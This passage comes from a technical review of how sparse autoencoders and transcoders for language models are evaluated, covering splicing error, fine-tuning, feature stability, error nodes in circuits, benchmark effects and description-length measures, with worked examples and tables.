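However, two of these four tests, SCR and TPP, are poor evidence. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on synthetic activations made from known features. A perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of the trained SAEs did, and TPP scores at the usual setting did not correlate with how well a dictionary's directions matched the true features. On a real model, both scores could fall as training went on. That leaves RAVEL and feature absorption as evidence against the end-to-end SAEs. Chanin's audit did not cover absorption. RAVEL's disentanglement score is highly repeatable on a single SAE, but that doesn't show how much it varies between training runs.

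Karvonen suspects that the low scores come from training on whole texts in order, which makes the activations in each batch similar. But the squared-error SAEs in the same comparison used the same unshuffled texts and scored higher. Unshuffled data could explain the difference only if it harms training on the output more than training on squared error. Increasing the batch size from 2 texts to 32 made little difference to the scores after fine-tuning, though Karvonen did not try this for full end-to-end training.

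The low scores may not be evidence against the end-to-end SAEs. As Karvonen points out, features that are faithful to the model's computation could be more entangled than those that score well on these tests.

The scores also depend on more than the dictionary. When Chen and colleagues adapted Gemma-2-2B to a frozen TopK SAE, the SAE's SCR score rose from 0.448 to 0.526 and its sparse probing score from 0.732 to 0.760, although its directions had not changed. The rise in sparse probing is below Chanin's threshold, and SCR is unreliable, but if the gains are real, they come from the adapted activations.

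Later work applied KL fine-tuning to transcoders. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, trained transcoders whose active features all have a strength of exactly 1, so that no information can hide in the strengths. They compared these with ordinary ones on SmolLM2-135M, a small language model. Both kinds had an extra linear path from the MLP's input to the output. Fine-tuning on KL divergence could reduce the damage from splicing, and it barely affected sparse probing:

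| Layer | Ordinary | Ordinary, fine-tuned | Binary | Binary, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4 | 69.1 | 64.5 | 64.0 |
| 9 | 60.3 | 60.4 | 66.9 | 67.8 |
| 18 | 64.7 | 66.4 | 68.2 | 68.9 |
| 27 | 74.7 | 74.5 | 76.4 | 77.3 |

The largest change was 1.7 points, and most changes were within the variation between the three training seeds. Quirke and colleagues write that binary transcoders overtook ordinary ones only after fine-tuning, but in their table the binary ones were already ahead at three of the four layers before fine-tuning. Either way, these results fit the idea that a short fine-tune leaves the features mostly unchanged.

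### Similar scores from different features

If fine-tuning preserves the features, it also preserves any faults in them, and good functional scores don't rule out such faults. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with SAEs of the same design trained on 500 million. The smaller runs preserved the model's loss nearly as well as the full ones and sometimes scored higher on automated interpretability.

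Their features matched much less well. Ghosh and colleagues paired the features of two SAEs one to one, once by their encoder vectors and once by their decoder vectors. A feature has a counterpart if both pairings choose the same partner. It counts as shared if both pairs of vectors also reach the cosine similarity of 0.7 that Paulo and Belrose required. The results for Gemma-2-2B were:

| SAE | Training tokens | Features with a counterpart | Shared features |
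|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

A feature and its counterpart can have very different meanings. In one pair with low similarity, the feature from the small run responded to the word "average" and nearby statistical expressions, while its counterpart responded to mathematical formatting and LaTeX code.

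The table doesn't compare two full runs with different seeds, which would provide a ceiling for the share of features that match. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data shared only 30% to 42% of their features by a similar standard, so 28.9% may not be as low as it seems. But two of the three example pairs in the paper have the same index in both SAEs, which suggests that the runs started from the same random weights. That would make matches more likely.

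*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) more directly challenges the use of output error as evidence of good features. It compared trained ReLU SAEs with versions whose decoder directions stayed close to random starting values. These nearly random dictionaries matched the trained ones on cross-entropy and KL divergence, and sometimes did better. With the decoder completely frozen, the scores were only modestly worse.

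Some unstable features may also have little to do with the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the transcoder features they could not match to single neurons were less likely to reappear when the transcoder was trained with another seed. These features also capture little of how the layer responds to small changes. They doubt that the model represents all of these features, even the ones that people can interpret.

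The success of fine-tuning would be better evidence that a dictionary has the right features if a poor dictionary were hard to correct. One could test this by giving a nearly random dictionary the same 25 million tokens of fine-tuning. If its output error fell by a similar share, easy correction would be weak evidence about the features. If it fell much less, Karvonen's result would support the view that squared-error training finds features the model uses.

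### What fine-tuning leaves unexplained

After fine-tuning, 50% to 80% of the original cross-entropy increase remains. The squared-error term probably doesn't cause this, because fine-tuning on KL divergence alone reached the same validation loss. Training on the combined loss from the start didn't reduce the increase further at most values of k either. The remaining increase more likely comes from the dictionary's limited size, the limited number of active directions, or the assumption that a sum of a few directions can describe an activation.

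Longer training on the output alone might still remove some of the output error. Chen and colleagues also trained end-to-end SAEs on KL divergence without a squared-error term. On Llama-3.2-1B, these eventually reached a lower loss than an ordinary SAE with an adapted model. On Gemma-2-2B they did not, but they may not have finished converging after more than a week of training.

The unexplained part of the activation also remains after fine-tuning. Researchers who trace circuits with SAEs often add the error vector as a separate node, and Karvonen notes that this node is often among the most important contributors to the behavior. Fine-tuning can reduce the node's effect on the output, but it doesn't show what the node contains. In the example with m, the prediction improves because another feature's vector is used in place of m more often, but m is still missing from the list of active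 features.

The remaining error is also much larger with several dictionaries. When Chen and colleagues spliced SAEs into seven layers of Llama-3.1-8B at once, the cross-entropy was 7.83 nats, and adapting the model reduced it to 2.78. With three SAEs, adaptation reduced it from 3.55 to 2.45. They trained the adapters with all the SAEs in place, so the adapters may have learned to correct that particular combination of errors, as the jointly trained transcoders of Bushnaq and colleagues did. Removing some SAEs without retraining the adapters would test this.

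## Do good averages predict behavior on particular tasks?

Researchers usually average both kinds of error over ordinary text, but they often use a dictionary to study one behavior, such as how a model picks the right verb form. A low average is weak evidence about a behavior that is rare in the evaluation text. If a fraction q of the tokens involve the behavior, the average KL divergence is

KL_avg = q × KL_task + (1 − q) × KL_rest

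KL divergence is never negative, so KL_task can be at most KL_avg/q. With an average of 0.1 nats and a behavior that occurs on 1% of tokens, the limit is 10 nats, which rules out almost nothing. Squared error has a limit of the same form. The cross-entropy increase doesn't, because decreases on other tokens can offset an increase on the task. These limits only cover the worst case, so we need experiments to find out how well averages predict error on particular tasks in practice.

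### Equal errors, different readouts

Two dictionaries can have the same activation error and L0 and still preserve different information. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proves this for linear readouts, which predict a property of the text from a weighted sum of the activation's entries. Ridge regression chooses the weights by minimizing the squared prediction error plus λ times the squared length of the weight vector. Deshpande fits one readout to the original activations and another to the reconstructions, and defines the readout distortion as the squared difference between their predictions:

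‖K_X y − K_X̂ y‖², with K_X = X(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀ

Each row of X is one of the n activations, and the matching row of X̂ is its reconstruction. The vector y contains the property's true values, and K_X y contains the predictions of the readout fitted to X.

The proof uses a two-dimensional example. Suppose there are two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and λ is 0.5. Dictionary A reconstructs them as (1.5, 0) and (0, 1), and dictionary B as (1, 0) and (0, 1.5). Both have a total squared error of 0.25 and use one direction per activation. For a property that only one of the activations has, the readout's prediction on that activation is t²/(t² + 1), where t is the activation's length. The predictions are therefore:

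| | Property of the first activation | Property of the second activation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Dictionary A | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Dictionary B | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Each dictionary has a distortion of 0.19² ≈ 0.037 on one property and zero on the other. The same construction works for any positive λ.

The example proves that squared error and L0 don't determine which readouts a reconstruction preserves, but it is a mild one. Both reconstructions still separate the two activations perfectly, and without the ridge penalty the refitted readouts would all predict 1. The distorted prediction of 0.69 is even closer to the true value than the original prediction.

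The difference between the two measures is larger when a dictionary leaves a direction out entirely. If the squared strengths along that direction add up to σ² over the n activations, leaving it out costs σ² in squared error but only

[σ²/(σ² + nλ)]²

in readout distortion, averaged over all possible properties and up to a constant factor. With nλ = 1, two directions with σ² of 100 and 10 have readout costs of 0.98 and 0.83. A direction with ten times the variance is thus only slightly more costly to lose, because the property was already easy to read from the weaker one. Both measures still rank the directions in the same order unless some properties count more than others.

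### Better averages, worse results on one task

Deshpande then added readout distortion to the training loss of three BatchTopK SAEs at layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Each had 16,384 directions, with about 32 active per token, and was paired with an ordinary SAE that started from the same weights and saw the same 100 million tokens in the same order. On held-out text, the new SAEs had 10.6% to 11.4% less readout distortion than the ordinary ones, and their activation error was very slightly lower.

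For random target values, the new SAE was clearly better in 67% to 69% of cases and clearly worse in 9% to 10%. These targets were arbitrary numbers assigned to groups of 128 tokens, so they don't correspond to meaningful properties of the text.

Deshpande also tested whether the new SAEs did more damage to the model's predictions on ordinary text. This noninferiority test checked whether the new SAEs were worse than the ordinary ones by more than 1%, a margin chosen in advance. The new SAEs passed in all three pairs, and their average KL divergence was 1% to 3% lower.

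But they did worse at indirect object identification (IOI), a standard test in interpretability research. The model is given an unfinished sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and must complete it with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. The original GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.66% of 2,048 prompts. The table compares the new SAE with the ordinary one in each pair.

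| Pair | Activation error (ratio) | KL divergence on web text (ratio) | IOI accuracy (difference in percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.991 | −2.39 |
| 2 | 0.997 | 0.974 | −0.88 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.978 | −1.51 |

The new SAE had lower activation error, readout distortion and average KL divergence in every pair, but IOI accuracy was also lower with it. The drop in accuracy is small, and the experiment covers one task at one layer. The averages may still help predict task accuracy, since the pair with the largest improvement in KL divergence lost the least accuracy, but three pairs are too few to establish a trend.

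The readout result and the IOI result are compatible because a refitted readout can adapt to the reconstruction, while the model's later layers can't. If a dictionary rotated every activation in the same way, refitted readouts would work as well as before, but the later layers would receive each feature in the wrong direction. Deshpande keeps squared error in the loss for this reason. Better readouts also didn't make concepts easier to find in individual features. In one pair of SAEs for Pythia-160M, classifiers limited to five directions did slightly worse with the new SAE, on average over 60 families of concepts.

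### Benchmark scores with a spliced model

Benchmarks test more of what a model can do than a single task like IOI. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) spliced SAEs, each allowed 64 active directions per token, into three models and tested the models on three multiple-choice benchmarks. The model must choose which of two nouns fits a blank in WinoGrande, which of two methods achieves an everyday goal in PIQA, and which of four endings best continues a passage in HellaSwag. Guessing would score 50%, 50% and 25%, respectively.

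The table shows results for Llama-3-8B with one layer spliced at a time. The KL divergence is measured on ordinary web text, in bits (one bit is about 0.69 nats).

| Spliced layer | KL divergence | WinoGrande | PIQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70.5% | 80.4% | 63.4% |
| 4 | 12.05 | 50.3% | 48.7% | 27.3% |
| 8 | 11.14 | 50.9% | 48.6% | 25.2% |
| 12 | 7.70 | 52.6% | 50.2% | 30.6% |
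| 16 | 5.93 | 56.1% | 59.7% | 40.3% |
| 20 | 3.87 | 56.0% | 63.5% | 44.1% |
| 24 | 2.96 | 64.6% | 73.6% | 54.1% |
| 28 | 3.06 | 59.2% | 76.2% | 56.2% |
| 30 | 1.11 | 61.9% | 76.2% | 58.2% |

Average KL divergence predicts large differences in benchmark scores well but is a poor guide to smaller ones. Where it is above 7 bits, the model is close to guessing, and where it is 3 bits or less, the model keeps much of its ability. Layers 24 and 28 have nearly the same KL divergence, but splicing at layer 28 gives a score 5.4 points lower on WinoGrande and 2 to 3 points higher on the other two benchmarks. Splicing at layer 30 gives little more than a third of layer 24's KL divergence but still a lower WinoGrande score. Some of these smaller differences could be noise in the benchmark scores.

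The damage is probably greater than these SAEs would normally cause, because they were trained with 192 active directions per token. Gemma-2B, with an SAE at layer 12, lost between 6 and 9 points on each benchmark. GPT-2 small lost one point on PIQA and HellaSwag and gained 0.7 on WinoGrande, but its original WinoGrande score was 51.0%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

An earlier paper, *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*, tested GPT-2 small on 1,000 passages from Lambada, a benchmark in which the model has to supply the last word. The model got 26.6% right. Splicing did little harm at early layers and appreciably more at late ones. Cross-entropy on these passages was about the same with splicing at layer 10 as at layer 11, but accuracy was lower at layer 11. Activation error had about the same distribution on passages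 the model got right with and without splicing, on those it got wrong both times, and on those where splicing changed the result, so it didn't distinguish success from failure either.

Accuracy depends on which word the model gives the highest probability, so it can improve when the correct word becomes less likely. If the correct word's probability falls from 0.30 to 0.25 while the top-ranked word's falls from 0.35 to 0.20, a wrong answer can become a right one. This happened on some of the Lambada passages. A benchmark score therefore does not fully measure whether splicing has preserved the model's behavior, even on that benchmark.

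The same work found a failure that an average over short texts would miss. The SAEs were trained on texts of 128 tokens, and beyond that length the number of active directions, the activation error and the damage to the model's loss all rose sharply, especially in the early layers.

### What a certificate of faithfulness covers

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal mainly sought a certificate, meaning a bound that holds for a whole distribution of texts with a stated probability. Their certificate uses the spliced model to bound the original model's average loss.

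They first make the loss bounded by mixing the model's predictions half and half with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. The loss on a text can then vary by at most Δ = log₂(1 + V) bits per token, where V is the size of the vocabulary. For Llama-3-8B this is about 17 bits. They also run the SAE on 2.24 million tokens of calibration text and record the set G of directions that become active at least once. With N new texts, the following holds with a probability of at least 95%:

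R ≤ R_G + D + Δη + sampling margin

- R is the original model's average loss over the whole distribution.
- R_G is the measured loss of the spliced model when the SAE can use only directions in G.
- D is the measured average of the absolute change in loss that splicing causes on each text.
- η is the share of the new texts that need a direction outside G.

The sampling margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B and 10,000 texts, the bound is about 6.2 + 0.9 + 0.05 + 0.75 = 7.9 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count a certificate as informative if it is below 16.97 bits, the loss from guessing uniformly. They apply this test to a stricter bound that would hold for every possible set of the same size as G. The stricter bound is 13.7 bits here. The SAEs at layers 20 to 30 pass with enough texts, but those at layers 4 to 16 would fail with any number.

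The SAE at layer 20 passes this weak test even though the spliced model's most likely token matches the original's only 36% of the time and its HellaSwag score falls from 63.4% to 44.1%. The bound is also on the original model's loss, which is easy to measure without an SAE. The measured loss is 5.29 bits, and a direct bound from the same 10,000 texts is 5.50 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that the direct bound is tighter, but they derive theirs through the SAE because that succeeds only if the reconstruction preserves enough of the model's predictive ability.

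D is the most useful term for that purpose. The lemma for D implies, with 95% confidence, that splicing at layer 30 changes the loss by at most 0.92 + 0.23 = 1.15 bits per token on average. Even this limit allows large failures on particular texts. The average change could be 0.92 bits if splicing had no effect on nearly 95% of texts and changed the loss by the maximum of 17 bits per token on the rest.

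The certificate assumes that the new texts are independent draws from the distribution of interest, and that the SAE and the set G are fixed before the texts are drawn. In this study the texts were 32-token pieces of C4, a collection of web pages. The bound rose above the level of uniform guessing when the input was random tokens, so the method detected an extreme change of distribution. The bound stayed below that level when random tokens replaced 15% of the text.

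The method can be used on text other than web text. A researcher studying IOI could sample thousands of IOI prompts and compute the bound for them, ideally with a stricter standard than uniform guessing. The result would apply only to prompts of that kind, and it would not show that the active directions are meaningful or that the model uses them as the researcher describes.

### Error nodes

When researchers trace how a model performs one task, they can measure how much the dictionary misses for that task in particular. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write each activation as an exact sum:

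x = Σ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε

where fᵢ is the strength of direction vᵢ, b is the decoder's bias and ε is the reconstruction error. They treat every fᵢ as a node in a graph of the model's computation, and they treat ε as one more node. This error node carries everything the dictionary missed, so the graph still computes exactly what the model does.

To find which nodes matter, they use pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a score m, here the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". A node's effect is the change in m when its value on one prompt replaces its value on the other. Testing every node separately would take too long, so they estimate the effects from gradients. If g is the gradient of m with respect to x, the simplest estimate of the total effect at one layer splits exactly into two parts:

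gᵀΔx = Σ Δfᵢ gᵀvᵢ + gᵀΔε

where Δ marks the difference between the two prompts. The sum is the effect that passes through the dictionary's features, and gᵀΔε is the effect that passes through the error node. For example, if the features account for a change of 1.5 and the error node for 0.5, a quarter of the effect passes through the part of the activation that the dictionary doesn't explain. This share can be large even when ε is a small part of the variance, because it depends on how ε differs between the two prompts and how well that difference lines up with the gradient. (Effects of opposite sign can also make it exceed 100%.)

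Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M. The reconstruction errors made up 1% to 15% of the variance. The researchers then looked for circuits for subject–verb agreement and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained when they set every node outside a circuit to its average value. Circuits built from the SAEs preserved most of the preference with fewer than 100 nodes, whereas circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 to preserve half.

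But these small circuits included error nodes. Removing the residual stream's error nodes severely disrupted the model and lowered the best performance a circuit of any size could reach. Removing those of the attention and MLP sublayers did less harm. *RelP* (2025), which introduces another method for estimating the effects, found the same pattern. We would expect the sublayers' error nodes to matter less, since each sublayer's output is only part of the residual stream. Removing the residual stream's error nodes at every layer also amounts to splicing in many SAEs at once, which caused severe damage in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

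In the opposite test, Marks and colleagues removed the circuit and kept everything else. Removing only a few nodes eliminated the model's ability to do the task, even with all the error nodes left in place. The features are therefore necessary for the task, but the model also needs some of what the dictionary missed. For instance, a feature might represent whether the subject is plural, while the error contains part of the information about where the relative clause ends.

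How much information passes through the error nodes depends on the behavior. In another experiment, Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using data in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. They found 67 features that influenced the classifier and removed the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, the classifier's agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected by chance, and its accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. The removal left the errors in place, so almost everything the classifier had used to detect gender must have passed through features that people could identify.

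Marks and colleagues noticed that error nodes generally accounted for a smaller share of the effect with better SAEs, and they suggest using this share to measure a dictionary's quality. Unlike average KL divergence, this measure would be specific to one task.

Many studies add the reconstruction error back and measure only the effect of removing features. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) does this with features that are active when a model picks up a pattern from its prompt. Removing them lowered accuracy by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points, depending on the SAE and the task, which was more than removing similar numbers of other, comparably active features did. This is good evidence that the features contribute to the task, but not that they are sufficient for it, because the model also had the information in the error.

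### Do the effects of features add up?

A circuit usually contains several features, and researchers often measure the effect of each one separately. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) asked whether those separate effects predict the effect of changing several features together. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer, removed different subsets of them, and recorded a behavioral score g, such as the difference between the logits of the right and wrong names in IOI. They approximated g by a constant plus a fixed contribution from each kept feature.

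They call the part this approximation misses the SAE additivity residual, or SAR:

SAR = (variance of g that the best additive approximation leaves unexplained) / (total variance of g)

with both variances taken over all subsets of the features. A SAR of zero means that the effects simply add up. Suppose there are two features, and removing either one lowers the score by 1, but removing both lowers it by 4. The four possible scores are 0, −1, −1 and −4, and their variance is 2.25. The best additive approximation gives 0.5, −1.5, −1.5 and −3.5. It is wrong by 0.5 each time, so the unexplained variance is 0.25 and the SAR is 0.25/2.25 ≈ 11%.

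Ma and colleagues fitted the approximation to 256 subsets and tested it on 128 others. Across the three models and six behaviors in their main comparison, the typical SAR was between 1.5% and 8%.

They also compared how well SAR and FVU predict two kinds of mistake by the additive approximation, using six SAEs at layer 17 of Gemma-3 1B. Sign error is the share of subsets for which the approximation wrongly predicts whether the score will rise or fall compared with the original model. Selection regret is how far the score of the subset it picks falls short of the best subset's score, as a share of the range of scores. The table gives rank correlations over 1,800 measurements per behavior.

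| Behavior | FVU and sign error | SAR and sign error | FVU and selection regret | SAR and selection regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a name | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Subject–verb agreement | −0.11 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| IOI | −0.01 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

FVU barely predicts these mistakes, but the comparison favors SAR in two ways. First, SAR measures how badly the additive approximation fits, and the mistakes come from the same approximation on the same subsets, so we should expect some correlation. Second, Ma and colleagues keep the reconstruction error in place throughout, as Marks and colleagues do in their graphs, so that keeping all 16 features gives back the original activation for every SAE. The model therefore never loses what the dictionary missed, which is what FVU measures, so the result doesn't show whether FVU predicts how well a spliced model performs these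 tasks.

Another of their experiments shows more clearly that SAR measures something the two usual errors can't. They replaced the 16 feature contributions with random mixtures of them that had the same sum and spanned the same subspace. This leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so its activation error and output error don't change either. But the original features had a lower SAR than the mixtures for all three models and all six behaviors. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, for example, the typical SAR was 2.2% for the features and 12.0% for the mixtures. In a few cases, such as numerical comparison in the same model, there was almost no difference.

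Low SAR for features that are already active doesn't guarantee that the effects of new interventions will be additive. Ma and colleagues also tested combinations of 16 published steering directions at different layers of Llama-3.1 8B, and scored each combination by accuracy on the question-answering benchmark MMLU-Pro. The additive approximation left 64% of the variance unexplained, and its ranking of the combinations correlated at 0.59 with the true ranking. Adding a term for each pair of directions raised the correlation to 0.78.

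## How to state how much of a model a dictionary explains

A benchmark score covers only one task, so a claim to have explained a whole model needs a unit that applies to everything the model does. The result depends heavily on the unit. The largest dictionary that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 scores 98.2% by one common measure and 10% by another.

### Why loss recovered is too generous

Suppose a model has a cross-entropy of 2 nats, which rises to 3 with a dictionary spliced in and to 13 with the activation set to zero. The loss recovered is then

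(13 − 3) / (13 − 2) = 10/11 ≈ 91%

But an increase of 1 nat is severe, because it cuts the typical probability of the correct token to 37% of its original value. The score is high only because zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens gives a loss of ln 50,257 ≈ 10.8, which would score 20% on this scale. A predictor that used only token frequencies, with a loss of perhaps 7.5, would score 50%.

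Scores for real dictionaries therefore cluster near the top of the scale. Delisle and Tan report the original cross-entropy and the increase from splicing for nine models. Even with uniform guessing as the baseline, their standard SAEs all score between 97% and 99%, yet the increase in cross-entropy is three times as large for Pythia-6.9B as for Gemma-2-9B.

Some researchers use a less destructive baseline. *SharedSAE* (2026) replaces each activation with the average activation instead of zero. If this raised the loss in the example to 8, the dictionary would score 5/6 ≈ 83%. Others still use zero ablation, for instance in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

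The baseline can't change the ranking of two dictionaries at the same layer of the same model, because the score always falls linearly as the spliced loss rises. It does affect comparisons between layers. A dictionary that raises the loss by 0.1 nats scores 99% if zeroing the activations raises it by 10 nats, as it might in the residual stream, but only 80% if zeroing them raises it by 0.5 nats, as it might for a single MLP.

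### How much training the spliced model is worth

Gao and colleagues proposed a different scale, which expresses the spliced loss as the share of the original model's pretraining compute needed to train a model to that loss. When their dictionary of 16 million directions was spliced into GPT-4, the loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

A scaling law shows how this can be compatible with a loss recovered of 98.2%. Suppose the loss falls with training compute C as

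H = E + A × C^(−α)

where E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. The spliced model is then worth this share of the original compute:

C_splice / C_orig = [(H_orig − E) / (H_splice − E)]^(1/α)

With E = 1.5 and α = 0.15, which are only illustrative values, the formula gives:

| Original loss | Increase from splicing | Equivalent share of compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 88% |
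| 2 | 0.1 | 30% |
| 2 | 0.18 | 13% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.07% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 77% |
| 4 | 1 | 11% |

With the dictionary that scored 91% in the first example, the model performs like one trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. If zeroing GPT-4's activations raises the loss by about 10 nats, a score of 98.2% means the dictionary raises it by 0.18 nats. The formula converts that to 13% of the compute, close to the reported 10%. The table also shows that the same increase in loss corresponds to a larger drop in compute for a strong model than for a weak one, because each further reduction in loss takes much more compute late in training.

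Few papers have used this measure since. Bushnaq and colleagues used it for VPD, their decomposition of a small model's weights, and knew of only one other example, the GPT-4 result. The table also lists loss recovered for comparison, with uniform guessing as the baseline.

| Parts of the weights kept | Cross-entropy | Loss recovered | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% | 100% |
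| All parts, without the remainder | 2.72 | 99.9% | 82.4% |
| Important parts, others scaled at random | 2.84 | 98.4% | 26.9% |
| Parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 97.2% | 11.8% |
| Parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 96.2% | 8.0% |

Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that VPD compares favorably with the GPT-4 dictionary, since it recovers 8% to 27% of the compute while replacing the whole model instead of one layer. They caution that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute with about the same efficiency.

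There are two further reasons for caution. Their model is very small, and a given increase in loss is probably equivalent to losing a smaller share of compute for such a model than for GPT-4. They also read the percentages off the model's own training curve, which gives higher percentages than training separate models would. A run stopped partway usually has a higher loss than a run planned for that amount of compute, partly because its learning rate has not yet come down.

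The measure is also hard to apply because it requires saved checkpoints or a reliable scaling law, which outsiders often lack. And 10% of the compute does not mean 10% of what the model has learned. A spliced model might keep its most advanced abilities but make small errors everywhere, unlike an undertrained model. The percentage roughly indicates how serious the damage is, but not what the dictionary missed.

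### Charging an explanation for its length

An explanation as complicated as the model itself can easily get a perfect score on any of these scales. Description length prevents this by counting the bits needed to state the explanation as well as the bits needed to correct its errors. The idea comes from the two-part code. As *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) describes it, a sender transmits a model and then the data encoded with that model's help, choosing the model that makes the total message shortest.

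Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, apply this to explanations of neural networks. The length of an explanation measures its complexity, and the length of the corrections it needs measures how unfaithful it is. Because researchers know the network exactly, they can fix how much error to allow and look for the simplest explanation within that limit, instead of minimizing the sum of the two lengths.

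The limit can apply to squared distance or to KL divergence, so this framework doesn't specify which error to use. Gauderis and colleagues require the limit to hold for each component of the network separately and for the final output. They argue that an explanation that reproduces each component must also reproduce the whole network. This is strictly true only if the allowed error is zero, since small errors can compound from layer to layer.

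For the model's output, the cost of an error needs no new definition, because KL divergence is already an extra code length. A divergence of 0.14 nats costs 0.14/0.693 ≈ 0.2 bits per token. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) calls the excess over the ideal code length redundancy. For n tokens, the total is

bits = L(explanation) + n × KL / ln 2

The balance between the two terms depends on n. A dictionary with 25,000 directions for GPT-2 small has 25,000 × 768 = 19.2 million numbers in its decoder, or about 154 million bits at 8 bits each. If doubling its size lowered the KL divergence by 0.01 nats, the reduction would offset the extra length only after about 11 billion tokens. The precision of those numbers is also a choice that affects the trade-off, so even here only the error term is free of arbitrary choices.

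### In activation space, the cost depends on precision

An activation consists of real numbers, and stating a real number exactly would take infinitely many bits. We therefore have to choose an acceptable error before we can count. For a number drawn from a normal distribution with variance σ², the fewest bits that allow a mean squared error of D are

R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D)

or zero if D is at least σ². Each further bit cuts the permitted error to a quarter.

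Suppose a dictionary explains 90% of the variance in every dimension. The error has a variance of 0.1σ², and correcting it takes ½ log₂(0.1σ²/D) bits. The table leaves out the bits needed to encode the dictionary and its strengths.

| Permitted error (share of variance) | Bits per dimension without the dictionary | Bits to correct the dictionary's error | Share of bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.66 | 0 | 100% |
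| 1% | 3.32 | 1.66 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 4.98 | 3.32 | 33% |
| 0.01% | 6.64 | 4.98 | 25% |

The same dictionary explains all of the activation or a quarter of it, depending on the precision, but it saves 1.66 bits per dimension in every row. It is therefore better to report the number of bits saved than the percentage. The number of bits saved is also less sensitive to massive activations than uncorrected explained variance, because a direction with enormous variance still counts as only one dimension.

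### Description length for sparse autoencoders

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed choosing SAEs by description length. They set a tolerance for either the squared error or the increase in cross-entropy, train several SAEs that meet it, and pick the one with the shortest description. The description consists of the feature strengths for every token plus the decoder. On a large dataset, the strengths make up most of its length because the decoder is included only once.

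For one token, the strengths take at most about

L0 × (B + log₂ N) bits

where N is the number of directions and B is the number of bits for each strength. The logarithm is the cost of saying which direction is active. It makes very wide dictionaries more expensive, which L0 alone does not. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026), by contrast, uses the number of active directions as the cost and treats the dictionary as shared equipment that costs nothing.

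Ayonrinde and colleagues considered an SAE for GPT-2 small with 25,000 directions, 65 of them active per token, and 7 bits per strength. Describing one token's activation with this SAE takes 65 × (7 + 14.6) ≈ 1,405 bits, compared with 7 × 768 = 5,376 bits for sending the activation directly. A dictionary with a separate direction for every possible text of 128 tokens is the other extreme. The paper gives 13,993 bits for it, but that figure comes from multiplying 7 by the logarithm, 1,999. Adding them, as the formula requires, gives 2,006 bits. The ordinary SAE still gives the shortest description of the three.

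They acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unfair because this SAE explains only 93% of the variance. We can correct for that by also counting the bits needed to send the error. If 7% of the variance remains in every dimension, the Gaussian formula implies that sending the error takes ½ log₂(1/0.07) ≈ 1.92 fewer bits per dimension than sending the activation, or about 1,473 fewer in all. The error therefore takes 5,376 − 1,473 = 3,903 bits, and the strengths bring the total to 5,308, only 1% less than sending the activation directly.

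A better code would help the SAE somewhat. Ignoring the order of the 65 active directions would save log₂(65!) ≈ 302 bits, and frequent directions could have shorter codewords. The saving would then be 7% or more. But the SAE would do worse if it mostly explained a few high-variance directions and left the others unexplained. At this precision, most of the bits describe the part of the activation that the SAE doesn't explain.

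A short description isn't necessarily useful. Text is a short description of GPT-2's activations, since it takes fewer than 16 bits per token and anyone who has the model can recompute the activations from it. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a condition called independent additivity, which requires that people can understand each feature separately and combine the explanations by adding them.

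Within that condition, description length can prevent unnecessary feature splitting. Suppose features A and B are each present on 10% of tokens. A dictionary can have one direction for each, or it can have three directions, for A alone, B alone and both together. The three-way version always has a lower L0, but not always a shorter description:

| How often A and B occur together | L0, two directions | L0, three directions | Bits, two directions | Bits, three directions |
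|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of tokens (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 8% of tokens | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

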